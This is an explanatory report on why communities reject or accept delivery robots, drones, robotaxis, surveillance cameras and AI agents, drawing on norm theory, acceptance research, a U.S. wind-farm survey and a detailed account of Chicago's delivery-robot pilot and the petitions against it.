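# Why communities reject robots, drones, surveillance systems and AI agents, and what predicts acceptance

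## Norms, bystanders and the forms that rejection takes

Autonomous machines now share streets, skies and websites with people who did not ask for them. Companies run delivery robots on pavements, fly delivery drones over houses and operate driverless taxis, while police forces and town councils install cameras that read licence plates. AI agents edit encyclopedias and submit code to volunteer software projects. These agents are programs, built on language models, that pursue a goal through many actions without a person approving each one. Some communities have accepted these machines with little fuss, while others have rejected them. Rejection here means any collective act that removes, blocks or limits a machine.

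The cases tend to begin when a deployer, meaning the company, agency or person responsible for a machine, brings it into a place. People who had no part in that decision find that the machine breaks some rule they live by, discover that their neighbours have noticed too, and act together. In October 2026 Living Streets, a British charity that campaigns for people on foot, called for a ban on delivery robots, which by its count already ran in seven towns and cities. "Our pavements are not for sale, they should be for people only," its spokesperson said in Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The Department for Transport had told Parliament in July that the robots run in partnership with local councils, which implies that someone had agreed to them. The charity wants all deliveries to stop until there has been a debate and a proper decision.

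Trujano (2026), in *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*, reported a smaller case in California the same day. A fleet of robots was surveying the condition of hundreds of the city's streets. One resident looked for rules on what could happen to the data and found basically none. A growing number of residents then asked the city to write some.

### Social norms, written and unwritten

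In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule of behaviour that people prefer to follow only while they hold two beliefs. The first is an empirical expectation that enough people around them follow the rule. The second is a normative expectation that enough people around them think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. Because the preference is conditional, someone who joins the back of a bus queue in one town may push forward in another where nobody queues.

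This distinguishes norms from conventions, moral rules and shared habits. A convention, such as shaking hands, needs only the first belief. A moral rule binds people whatever others do. A habit that everyone shares is not a norm if people would follow it regardless of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not their neighbours do.

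Bicchieri uses game theory to show why people enforce norms. Suppose two shopkeepers share a stretch of pavement, and each can put an advertising board on it. Each does best if only he has a board, second best if neither does, third best if both do, and worst if only his rival does. Whatever the rival does, each gains by putting a board out, so both do, and both end up with their third choice. A norm against boards changes the ranking, because a shopkeeper who breaks it loses customers and gets talked about. Each then does best by keeping the pavement clear, but only while he expects the other to do the same. Breaking a norm therefore harms other people, whereas ignoring a convention mostly hurts the person who ignores it. Bicchieri traces the gossip, ridicule and ostracism that follow a breach to this difference.

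Social norms apply awkwardly to machines. A delivery robot has no beliefs about what pedestrians expect of it and loses nothing when they mock it, so an effective sanction has to affect the robot's deployer or physically interfere with the robot.

As Bicchieri describes legal rules, the state sets out explicitly whom they bind, when they apply and the penalty for breaking them. Social norms are often unspoken, and usually nobody can say when they began. On a pavement, a bylaw against cycling is a written rule, and stepping aside for someone with a white cane is an unwritten one. Online projects also have both kinds. A software project's contribution guide may require tests with every pull request (a proposed change to the code). The project may not say anywhere that newcomers should ask before rewriting half the program, but a newcomer who doesn't ask will still annoy the maintainers, the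 often unpaid people who review contributions and decide what goes in.

An engineer can read a written rule and program a machine to obey it, but a deployer may discover an unwritten rule only once people are angry. Unwritten rules are also harder to change. British ministers plan to use a Bill to create a lawful route for pavement robots, but there is no comparable procedure for changing what pedestrians expect of one another.

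### Users and bystanders

Researchers have long treated acceptance of a technology as willingness to use it. Their standard tool is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989. It uses a technology's perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use to predict whether a person intends to use it, and that intention to predict whether she does. Later researchers added further inputs for robots, including perceived safety, enjoyment and anxiety, but they were still predicting use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, also defines acceptance as willingness to use it.

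Technology acceptance models predict whether people intend to use a machine from how useful and easy to use they find it. They do not fit bystanders, who are affected by a machine they did not choose, buy or use. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has no controls to work and no intention to use it, and its usefulness goes to whoever ordered the food. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, noting that pedestrians' meetings with delivery robots are unplanned and unsolicited. They proposed a separate concept, existence acceptance, which is a bystander's approval of a machine's presence in a shared space, and explored an alternative model in an online study of 185 people. Existence acceptance can be measured with a single question. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept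 Robot in Public Space?*, asked people in Germany and Japan whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city, on a scale from "not at all" to "completely".

Customers' satisfaction with a robot and bystanders' acceptance of it can diverge without anyone at the company noticing. If robots deliver dinner to 200 households in a district of 10,000 people, a survey of the customers might be very positive, but it wouldn't measure the opinions of pedestrians who step around the robots each evening. Even someone who orders from the robot on a wet night may want it off her own street.

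Bystanders also ask different questions from customers. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) put two wheeled rubbish bins in a Manhattan plaza for a total of ten hours. Hidden operators steered the bins, and no signs explained them. The researchers logged 274 interactions and interviewed 65 people or groups. Many interviewees called the bins cute or creepy, but many also wanted to know who had put them there, who profited and who would see the footage from the cameras on top. Fourteen people raised privacy. A questionnaire about usefulness and ease of use would capture hardly any of these concerns.

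Bystanders can also be generous to robots. In the early days of a delivery-robot service in Tallinn, passers-by freed machines that had got stuck in the snow. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) cites this as an extreme example of how pedestrians accommodate robots. These people were doing unpaid work for a company whose product they may never have bought.

### Forms of rejection

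Rejection comes in degrees. The mildest is a complaint, in which one person asks someone in authority to act. A complaint alone does not stop or remove the machine, and it becomes part of a rejection only when others join in.

A petition combines individual complaints in public. The charity Living Streets runs one in the form of a letter. On its campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, a resident enters a postcode and the charity addresses the letter to the leader of the local council. A petition also lets each signer see that others agree, which private complaints cannot do. Bicchieri describes a state called pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group dislike a practice but don't object, because each assumes from the others' silence that they are content with it. A long list of names helps people learn that others share their dislike and trust that they will act, both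 of which Bicchieri considers necessary to end this state.

A moratorium stops the use of a machine temporarily, usually until some condition is met. The Living Streets letter, for example, calls for councils to halt planned robot services while the government considers a legal framework. A ban has no end date, and cancelling a contract has much the same effect when the town is the deployer's customer. Online, the equivalents are a policy against contributions from AI agents and a block on the account an agent uses.

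Sabotage is the most forceful form of rejection and the only one that needs no permission. In Manhattan, Bu and colleagues filmed a man following one of the robot bins, pointing at it and asking passers-by who was doing this. When one said she loved the robots, he pulled the bin over and walked off. The researchers assume he took it for a surveillance device, but they never interviewed him.

How forcefully people reject a robot doesn't reliably show how many of them oppose it. One person can topple a robot in a plaza full of people who like it, while a ban normally requires a council majority or a decision by an accountable official. Communities also skip steps or take several at once, as Living Streets does when it asks for a halt and a ban in the same campaign.

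### What each kind of evidence can show

Complaints show what bothers people and where, but they are a poor measure of how many people are bothered, since a handful of individuals can file most of them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025* counts 26,390 complaints and inquiries from 6,947 people. Just 168 of those people sent 62 per cent of the total, and one person in Denton, Texas, sent 3,387. Drones accounted for only 165 complaints, and ten people sent 41 per cent of those.

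Complaints about older technologies can also come mostly from a few people. Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, found that a single house in Washington had produced 6,852 of the 8,760 complaints that Reagan National Airport received in 2015. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented university institute, they worried that such callers had made noise rules too strict. But research on city complaint lines gives good reason to doubt that everyone who stayed silent was content.

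*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared New York buildings in similar physical condition and found neighbourhoods whose residents rarely or never rang 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems, even when they lacked proper heat or hot water. Income, household type and command of English all affected whether people reported. Because unreported problems leave no record, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg used duplicate reports to measure under-reporting in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022). If a fallen tree draws five reports within a day in one district and a similar tree draws a second report only after a week in another, people in the second district are slower to report, however many trees have fallen in each. According to *Scaling the Queue* (2026), the method covered over 100,000 reports in New York and over 900,000 in Chicago. It revealed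 large gaps by social and economic status. Complaint counts therefore give too much weight to a few persistent complainers and miss people who don't expect an official to listen.

Petitions show that an objection has organisers and supporters, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the people who saw the petition and declined to sign. The organiser also chooses the argument, so signers' own reasons may differ from it.

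Polls have a known denominator if the pollster reports the sample. Living Streets cited a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of respondents said that delivery robots should not be on pavements, but gave neither its sample size nor its dates. The charity's campaign page puts the figure at "half of Britons". Opinion may have hardened between two polls, or someone may have rounded, but it is impossible to tell without the dates. Local counts can also contradict each other, as they did over drones in one Canberra suburb. Moreover, a poll of this kind asks what respondents themselves think is right. Bicchieri argues that such private beliefs predict behaviour badly compared with what people believe their neighbours think, so a majority may oppose robots in a poll and never act on that view.

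A vote is the best evidence that a community has decided to accept or reject a technology, but it is weaker evidence of why. Councillors vote on the price and the supplier as well as the technology, with an election in mind, and a referendum counts only the people who turn out. When a vote and a well-documented poll agree, there is little doubt about the community's position, though its reasons may still be disputed.

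Experiments can test why people accept or reject a robot. A researcher who shows a random half of a sample a noisy robot and the other half a quiet one can attribute the difference in answers to the noise. Such experiments are scarce. Biały and colleagues found that nearly 60 per cent of the studies in their review relied on surveys and only 12.4 per cent on survey experiments. The experiments' usual weakness is that participants only see a picture of the robot or read a description of it. Someone who tolerates a robot on a screen may object to meeting one on a narrow pavement while pushing a pushchair.

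Observing people in the street avoids that problem and includes indifferent people, whom complaints and petitions leave out. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in busy urban spots, for much of the time most passers-by did not notice the robot. Film does not show people's motives, however, so Bu and colleagues could see who hugged or kicked a bin, but not why.

Online communities leave a log of their decisions, unlike streets. A public software project records who sent each pull request, what reviewers wrote and whether a maintainer merged it. Researchers can therefore count both acceptances and refusals without waiting for anyone to complain. But maintainers often close a request without giving a reason, or give a polite one, and an AI agent's contribution that nobody recognised as such is logged as a person's work.

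## Four explanations of why communities reject machines

People who build these machines, study them or campaign against them tend to explain rejection in one of four ways. Many engineers blame what the machine does. Some observers think people resist whatever is unfamiliar and will get used to it. Petition organisers often complain that nobody asked the people affected, and unions often complain that a company benefits while others lose out.

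Opponents combine these reasons. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that more than 800 people in Chicago signed a petition to pause the city's trial of delivery robots. They wanted the city to release its findings on safety and disabled access, hold a public hearing on those findings and the effect on local jobs, and set clear rules. Their demands involve conduct, consent and distribution. There is less sign of unfamiliarity, since Josh Robertson, who started the petition, is a Star Wars fan who at first welcomed the robots.

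The explanations still need separating because they call for different remedies. After two collisions in seven days in Chicago, the robot company Serve promised improvements, Government Technology reported, while Kyle Lucas of the pedestrian group Better Streets Chicago wanted the robots "sent packing". Better software might win over Lucas's supporters if they object to the collisions, but it won't if they object to a company putting vehicles on their pavements at all.

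### Conduct

On this view, people reject machines that block, startle, annoy or ignore them, and will accept machines that behave better. Many researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots deal with each other, work on this assumption. In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) draw on 42 years of combined experience to list 48 topics that a team should consider before, during and after a deployment. They describe robots that stop abruptly and make passers-by jump aside, and robots that seem unpredictable because they give no sign of what they will do next. They say they would have avoided many of their own failures if they had known what colleagues already knew.

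In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle article carried by Mass Transit, self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton said that human drivers follow the rules only to the extent that they fear a ticket. He argued that if a robotaxi company is given a rule, all its cars will obey it.

Some disability advocates also want differently designed robots rather than none. In *The robots occupying our sidewalks* (2020), Girma, who is deaf-blind, described a delivery robot that stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there, though she could walk round it. She asks companies and cities to plan for accessibility early and to include disabled people in the work. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, every participant suggested that robots should make a distinctive sound. But participants also felt uncomfortable sharing narrow pavements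 with robots at all, which a sound would not change.

This explanation is based on expectancy violations theory, which the communication scholar Judee Burgoon began developing in the 1970s to explain reactions to people who stand too close or too far away. People notice when behaviour in an encounter departs far enough from what they expect, and then judge whether the departure is welcome and how much it matters. That judgement depends on who broke the norm, where, and how important the norm is, according to *RENOVI* (2024), a paper on repairing norm violations in conversation. A robot parked across a wheelchair ramp should therefore cause more anger than the same robot parked in an empty plaza.

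People seem to hold machines to norms. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 participants each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a robot, and those whose robot cheated, cursed or insulted them reacted with strong emotion.

Behaviour can be expected or unexpected, and welcome or unwelcome. Burgoon and colleagues tested all four combinations with a machine partner in a 2016 experiment, which *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises. People found the machine most attractive to work with when it surprised them pleasantly, and in that case they preferred it to human partners. Unpleasant behaviour was just as harmful when people expected it as when it surprised them, although the researchers had predicted that unpleasant surprises would do the most harm. If this also holds on the street, deployers would gain nothing by warning residents that a robot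 will behave unpleasantly.

Good behaviour can also raise people's expectations, so an improved robot may draw complaints that nobody would have made about the old one. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) studied robots meeting people during evacuations and found that people felt calmer when a robot pulled into a refuge niche to let them pass. The researchers propose that a robot that navigates actively looks socially competent, so people blame it more than a clumsier robot when it ignores a niche.

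### Familiarity

Templeton also thinks much of the opposition will pass. He told the Chronicle that people used to be very scared of elevators, which also once had drivers. He expects anxiety about self-driving cars to fade with exposure in the same way. Waymo, which runs robotaxis and has an obvious interest in the argument, puts elevators first in its list of automated transport that people were once wary of. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, includes elevators among older precedents for driverless transport, along with horses that found their own way home.

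Elevators are a weak precedent for whether bystanders will get used to a machine, because they hardly affect anyone who doesn't ride them. Their history shows at most that users get used to a machine. People who look for precedents in hindsight also tend to pick technologies that succeeded.

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argues more convincingly in the university's *The first U.S. population to experience drone delivery* that speculating about a technology is different from experiencing it. He says scholars have found for 60 years that "familiarity breeds acceptance". He had just helped survey Christiansburg, Virginia, where residents who lived with delivery drones liked them far more than people in other surveys had liked the idea. If he is right, a poll taken before launch measures what people imagine, and a town that acts on it may ban something its residents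 would have come to like.

The simplest explanation based on familiarity is what psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, some many times and others rarely. People tended to prefer the ones they had seen most often, although they had gained nothing from seeing them. If the effect applies to robots, opposition should fall as people encounter them more often, even if the robots, their owners and the rules stay the same. However, later experiments suggest that repeated exposure does not help, and may make things worse, when people dislike something from the start.

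Measurements of bystanders' existence acceptance give the idea limited support. In Zeng and colleagues' survey in Germany and Japan, experience with robots affected acceptance only through other factors, while trust and social norms had the largest total effects in both countries. The researchers inferred the order of cause and effect from statistical patterns in a single survey, and most respondents had little experience with robots, so the results are weak evidence of how years of living beside a robot would affect acceptance.

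### Consent

Others object that nobody asked them and that nobody is accountable for the machine. The charity Living Streets complains in *Pavement Overload* that the people most at risk from delivery robots, including blind people and wheelchair users, "had no say whatsoever". It adds in its petition that some robots operate without consent from the council or local people. Its chief executive, Catherine Woodhead, objects that the robots use pavements "with no authority", which Living Streets considers unthinkable for a vehicle on the road.

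The strongest case for this explanation is that a decision can be good without being legitimate. Even if a robot is quiet, careful and useful, residents may still be entitled to decide whether it belongs on their pavement. If they can comment only on its colour, they have not consented to its presence. Civil-liberties groups extend the argument to surveillance. Under the theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which the information arose. Volunteer editors of online encyclopedias apply the argument to AI agents when they ask who approved an agent and who will fix its mistakes.

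The relevant theory is procedural justice. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker had people take part in simulated legal disputes. Whether they won or lost, participants thought a procedure was fairer when they could control how their side presented its evidence. For machines in shared spaces, a procedure is fair when the people deciding tell those affected, listen to them and let them change or refuse the decision. At a public meeting held after the contract is signed, people are told and heard but can't change or refuse the decision.

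The consent explanation is the only one of the four whose remedy, asking the community for permission, may end in rejection. A deployer who asks sincerely has to accept a refusal, and a refusal then shows that the procedure worked.

### Distribution

The last explanation is that people object when others get the benefits of a machine and they bear the disadvantages. Unions make this argument about jobs. Wilkins's *Self-Driving Taxis Poised for Vicious Backlash* quotes Tom Mari, president of a Boston branch of the Teamsters union, as saying of driverless vehicles that "these machines don't benefit working people". Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, makes the argument about road space. Robotaxis drive empty part of the time, which adds traffic for everyone else, and The Autopian reported his view that they serve "the privileged" while making the whole transport system less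 efficient.

On pavements, robots take space from pedestrians. A campaigner writing for Living Streets argues that bicycles can already deliver parcels without emissions, but technology companies prefer robots because bicycles need a paid rider. The campaigner says this takes space from the people with the least to spare. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots made them compete for the pavement. Robots also inconvenience other pedestrians, though less severely. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), researchers walked alongside delivery robots and saw people continually giving way to them, while the robots gave way much less often.

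This resembles the problem of where to put a waste site, a prison or a wind farm. The benefits spread across a country or go to a developer, while people nearby live with the noise, risk or spoiled view. They may accept that society needs the facility and still think it unfair that they have to live with its drawbacks. The obvious remedy is to pay them or give them a share of the benefits.

Payment can backfire, however. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, reports that Swiss support for hosting a nuclear waste repository fell strongly once residents were offered compensation. In his paper with Felix Oberholzer-Gee, summarised in Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), willingness to accept the site dropped from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent among 305 residents and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent among another 206. Changing the amount made no difference. Frey argues that money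 crowded out civic duty, because people who would have hosted the site as a service to the country did not want to do it for a fee.

Operators might avoid this by sharing something bystanders can use. Coco Robotics, which operates about 1,000 delivery robots, agreed in April 2026 to send the hazards its robots detect to BlindSquare, a navigation app for blind people. The app speaks a warning about ten metres before the obstacle, according to Gioino (2026), *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*. BlindSquare's developer, Ilkka Pirttimaa, prefers such fixes to bans. But disability groups disagree about the robots. Transport for All, a British group, supports the campaign against legalising them, according to Road Safety GB's *Living Streets raises concerns over delivery robots operating on UK pavements*.

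### All four explanations in one survey of wind-farm neighbours

Few studies of robots measure more than one or two of these explanations. Research on wind turbines, which companies also place among people who mostly did not ask for them, covers more. One large survey measures conduct, familiarity, consent and distribution together.

*Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen, Firestone and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a random sample of 1,705 people living within 8 kilometres of an American turbine. After weighting the answers to match the population, it found that 57 per cent felt positive or very positive about their local project, 34 per cent neutral and 8 per cent negative or very negative. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each factor moved a person's attitude on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), holding the others constant. They ran the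 regression three times, adding more of the respondents' opinions as factors each time.

| Factor | Circumstances only | Adding perceived fairness | Adding other opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears turbines indoors, windows closed | −1.13 | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| Hears turbines on the property, not indoors | −0.48 | −0.30 | −0.10 (n.s.) |
| Moved in after construction began | +0.29 | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| Receives payment, hosts no turbine | +0.53 | +0.20 | +0.07 (n.s.) |
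| Hosts a turbine | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.09 (n.s.) |
| Thinks planning was "not at all" fair | – | −1.12 | −0.37 |
| Thinks planning was "very" fair | – | +1.15 | +0.55 |
| Share of variation in attitudes explained | 19% | 37% | 66% |

Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The fairness estimates compare people with neighbours who thought the process was "somewhat" fair or had not known about the project.

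A machine's conduct matters in these figures. Before opinions are taken into account, people who hear turbines through closed windows are more than a point less positive than people who never hear them. Merely seeing a turbine makes no measurable difference.

Of everything Hoen and colleagues measured, perceived fairness has the strongest link with attitude, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Adding it to the model nearly doubles the variation explained and shrinks the estimates for noise and payment. People who hear the turbines tend to think the planning was unfair, and people who receive money tend to think it was fair, so some of the apparent effect of noise or money may be due to consent. The causation could also run the other way, because people who dislike a turbine may decide afterwards that the planning was unfair.

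Payment helps somewhat, but its effect disappears once the model includes people's wider views about wind power. The researchers conclude that compensation is not a complete solution. Earlier studies they review found that paying only some residents can increase conflict, and that people may see the money as a bribe.

Familiarity has the weakest support of the four explanations. Neighbours of older wind projects are slightly more positive about them, but the difference could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that people who moved in after construction are more positive, probably because people who dislike turbines buy houses elsewhere. A community's average opinion can therefore improve over the years without any resident changing their mind.

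The survey has two large gaps. It covers only projects that developers built, which leaves out communities that stopped one, and it questioned people only once. A smaller study in Michigan helps with the second gap. Researchers surveyed residents of nine townships with turbines in 2014 and the same people again in 2016, according to the University of Michigan's *Perceptions play big role in how residents feel about wind energy* (2019). Average attitudes hardly changed, but landowners who resented the planning process saw far more harm from the turbines, including noise and damage to health, in 2016 than in 2014.

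### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation expects opposition to respond to a different change. In practice several changes usually happen at once.

Improvements in a machine and growing familiarity with it most often occur together. A company updates its robots' software while residents get used to them, so if complaints fall after three years, either better conduct or familiarity could explain it. Researchers can separate the two explanations only when a machine stays the same while people's exposure to it grows, or when it changes overnight.

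Asking permission also makes the explanations hard to tell apart. The Mid-Atlantic Aviation Partnership's *Perspectives on drone delivery* describes how the drone operator in Christiansburg and a university test centre spent months talking to residents before flights began. Those conversations gave residents a hearing and also made the drones familiar, so either could explain their later approval. Negotiations often give communities money as well as a say, in which case the consent and distribution explanations both predict that opposition will fall.

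The conduct and distribution explanations overlap when the machine's behaviour is itself the harm. A robot that stops blocking a wheelchair ramp behaves better and also places less of a burden on wheelchair users. The explanations differ over harms that better behaviour cannot reduce, such as lost wages.

If opposition persists after machines improve and people have had long exposure to them, that counts against conduct and familiarity but doesn't show whether consent or distribution is the better explanation. Testing that would require seeking permission without offering a share of the gains, or sharing the gains without asking permission. Opponents' stated reasons may not settle the question either. A drivers' union with jobs at stake made an argument about consent in its *Robotaxi Open Letter*, objecting to making the public "unwilling test subjects".

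The table sets out what each explanation predicts for opposition when only one thing changes.

| Explanation | The machine improves | Time passes | Someone seeks permission | The deployer shares benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Falls, though expectations may rise | Little change if the machine stays the same | Little change | Little change |
| Familiarity | Little change; a new design may seem strange again | Falls | Little change, unless the consultation introduces people to the machine | Little change, unless more people use the machine |
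| Consent | Little change | Persists, and may grow among people who felt ignored | Falls if people could have refused; they may still refuse | Little change; an offer may look like a bribe |
| Distribution | Little change; may grow if better machines replace more workers | Persists, and may grow with the fleet | Little change unless the terms change | Falls, unless payment crowds out goodwill |

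## Which behaviours turn people against delivery robots

Chicago allowed delivery robots as an experiment, and its residents have since compiled an unusually full record of what the robots did. In July 2022 Mayor Lori Lightfoot proposed a small pilot in which companies with two-year, non-renewable permits would use robots to deliver restaurant food to nearby customers. The transport commissioner wanted to know whether robots could "safely replace vehicle trips without inconveniencing other sidewalk users", according to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022). Officials told the trade publication Smart Cities Dive that they would probably assess the pilot halfway through and would check for complaints to the city's 311 line.

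Coco Robotics got its licence in November 2024 and started in two of the city's 50 wards, each of which elects one alderman to the council. McDevitt reported that an alderman proposed renewing Coco's supposedly non-renewable permit in May 2025. A committee agreed, according to The Daily Line, a political news service. Serve Robotics then launched 50 robots across much of the North and West Sides in September. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city, according to the GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026). The city didn't give the robots their own 311 complaint category until December 2025, a year after the first ones arrived.

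By then Josh Robertson's petition to pause the pilot was well under way. He had hoped for 250 signatures, but it had 1,000 by Thanksgiving and more than 3,600 by mid-February 2026, according to the campaign's own page, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (No Sidewalk Bots, 2025). More than 900 signers had also described an incident in an optional part of the form.

Early in 2026 both companies tried to expand across the 1st Ward, and its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents. His *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026) reported that 83.7 per cent of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. La Spata refused the expansion but let Coco keep the small area it already served. Futurism's *You've Been Served* put the number of responses at roughly 500, about 1 per cent of an average ward's population, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to answer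 such a survey. Opinion in other wards is harder to judge, though Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that one alderman had heard few complaints.

A Serve robot smashed into a glass bus shelter on 22 March 2026, and a Coco robot smashed into another two days later. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three of the robot's sensors had failed at once. Coco blamed its crash on dull light, which hid the glass from the sensors, and on a remote operator who tried to get round a post by driving through the shelter. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near shelters, and Coco told its operators never to drive through one. Serve also placed an advertisement on the repaired shelter that joked about the crash in the robot's voice.

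The pilot continued after both crashes. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing the city what needed to improve, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. In June, Serve and the local alderman co-hosted a lunch giveaway in the 6th Ward. In September, a runner filmed a group of Coco robots blocking a pavement. Coco apologised and told ABC7 Chicago that an error had made several robots change route simultaneously as they left their station (*Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk*, 2026). The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council votes to continue it.

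### What people complained about

By late November 2025, the most common theme in the petition's responses was robots blocking the way, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. People described robots that stopped in the middle of a pavement or a crossing. In *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* (Jordan, 2025), a man in Lincoln Park said that several robots sometimes waited together outside a restaurant and took up much of the pavement. Other reports mentioned robots blocking doorways and interfering with emergency vehicles.

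Delivery robots also obstruct pedestrians when they stop suddenly. Engineers may program a robot to stop whenever its software can't determine what to do, because a stationary robot can't run into anyone. But on a narrow pavement it gets in people's way, and someone walking close behind has to stop too. Making robots more cautious may therefore reduce collisions but block pedestrians more often.

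Robots annoyed people by failing to yield, even without touching them. Robertson told CBS News that his family "instinctively got out of its way" when a robot came towards them with its headlights on. He compared this to reacting to a vehicle in your lane, except that his family was in the pedestrians' space. Robots sometimes yielded. *My neighborhood is pushing back against sidewalk delivery robots*, by a Chicago resident, describes one that waited while she took her pushchair up a kerb ramp, and reports that her first encounters were mostly polite.

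Collisions were rarer but more serious. One woman told Jordan that a robot had "rammed straight into the back of my leg". Anthony Jonas turned a corner, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its visibility flag. He needed stitches. Others said robots had run over their feet.

Serve defends its robots by saying that each carries only 1/3,000 of a car's kinetic energy. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass times speed squared, so a 220-pound robot at its top speed of 5 miles an hour has about 1/650 of the energy of a two-ton car at 30. The ratio reaches 1/3,000 only when the car is going about 64. Even at 1/650, the robot is far less likely than the car to kill someone, but the comparison doesn't show how often robots get in people's way.

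People also complained about noise, but gave little detail. Filming is a bigger concern. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, and people cannot tell by looking at a robot what its owner does with the footage. Some petitioners used the incident form to raise surveillance rather than anything a robot had done to them. On 9 October 2026 two customers filed proposed class actions accusing Coco and Serve of scanning their faces and hands without the written consent that Illinois law requires. The customers also allege that the robots scan people they pass on the pavement (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*). Both companies deny the claims.

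### The same complaints in other cities

People in other cities have also objected that the robots get in the way and endanger those who can't move aside quickly. In 2017, San Francisco city supervisor Norman Yee first sought a complete ban, citing the safety of older people, children and disabled people. The city instead introduced permits that allowed nine robots at a time, at no more than 3 miles an hour and with a human minder close by. It also confined them to industrial districts with little foot traffic, which reduced encounters with pedestrians regardless of how well the robots behaved.

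Toronto went further in December 2021 and barred delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes. Its disability advisers had warned that the machines were a hazard to people with limited mobility or sight. Neither city had many robots at the time. According to Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, a few incidents involving small numbers of robots were enough to provoke a backlash in Canada. Most residents there would never have had a bad encounter with a robot, so the frequency of such encounters can't fully explain the opposition.

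Delivery robots had become a common sight in Glendale, California, before the council voted 3–2 to suspend them. According to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*, the council wanted to learn who was running the robots and how they affected the community. It was not responding to a particular breach.

The British campaign against legalising the robots also complains of obstruction. Feedbagel's *Campaign urges UK public to oppose legalisation of delivery robots on pavements* repeats the campaigners' false claim that Chicago has banned delivery robots. One of the city's wards did refuse to let them expand.

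Robertson's campaign in Chicago and Living Streets in Britain use nearly the same slogan, that pavements are for people, not delivery robots. Robots can't meet that demand by yielding more often. Yet campaigners' examples are nearly all of robots behaving badly, probably because an injury, such as one to an eyelid, is more likely to persuade undecided neighbours than a principle is.

### What a blocked kerb ramp costs

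Most pedestrians can step off the kerb to get past a stationary robot, but a wheelchair user may not be able to. A kerb ramp is often the only place nearby where she can move between the road and the pavement, so a robot parked at the top of one blocks her way. If she is on the pavement, she has to wait or find another ramp, perhaps at the far end of the block. If she is already crossing, she is stuck in the road while the lights change.

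Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, said that in 2019 she was crossing a busy street in her wheelchair when she found a delivery robot stopped on the ramp ahead of her. The university paused its robot trial after she complained publicly. The robot had hit nobody, and it may well have stopped because its software rated that as the safe choice. The company could not have learned of the danger the robot caused from its speed or collision record.

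Delivery robots can block the cues that blind pedestrians use to find their way. Many use a long white cane to follow a wall or the edge of the pavement, and rely on textured paving at a ramp to find the crossing and line themselves up with it. A robot standing on that paving hides it. Walking round the robot also means leaving the line they were following, which may be hard to find again. A parked car or a café table can cause the same trouble, but people can learn where tables usually are. A robot may be somewhere else a minute later, and a quiet electric one may give no warning before the cane hits it.

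An average of all encounters hides harms like these. Suppose a robot delays 1,000 people by one second each and strands one wheelchair user in the road for thirty seconds. The mean delay is barely over a second. A city that wants to know whether its pavements are accessible has to count blocked ramps separately.

### Pedestrians do much of the work

Field studies suggest that delivery robots get through busy streets largely because people let them, and not only because they navigate well. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2024), Hannah Pelikan, Stuart Reeves and Marina Cantarutti analysed video of delivery robots among people going about their day. Few people stopped to interact with the robots, and most made a small adjustment or ignored them. The researchers argue that people effectively grant a robot passage by making room for it.

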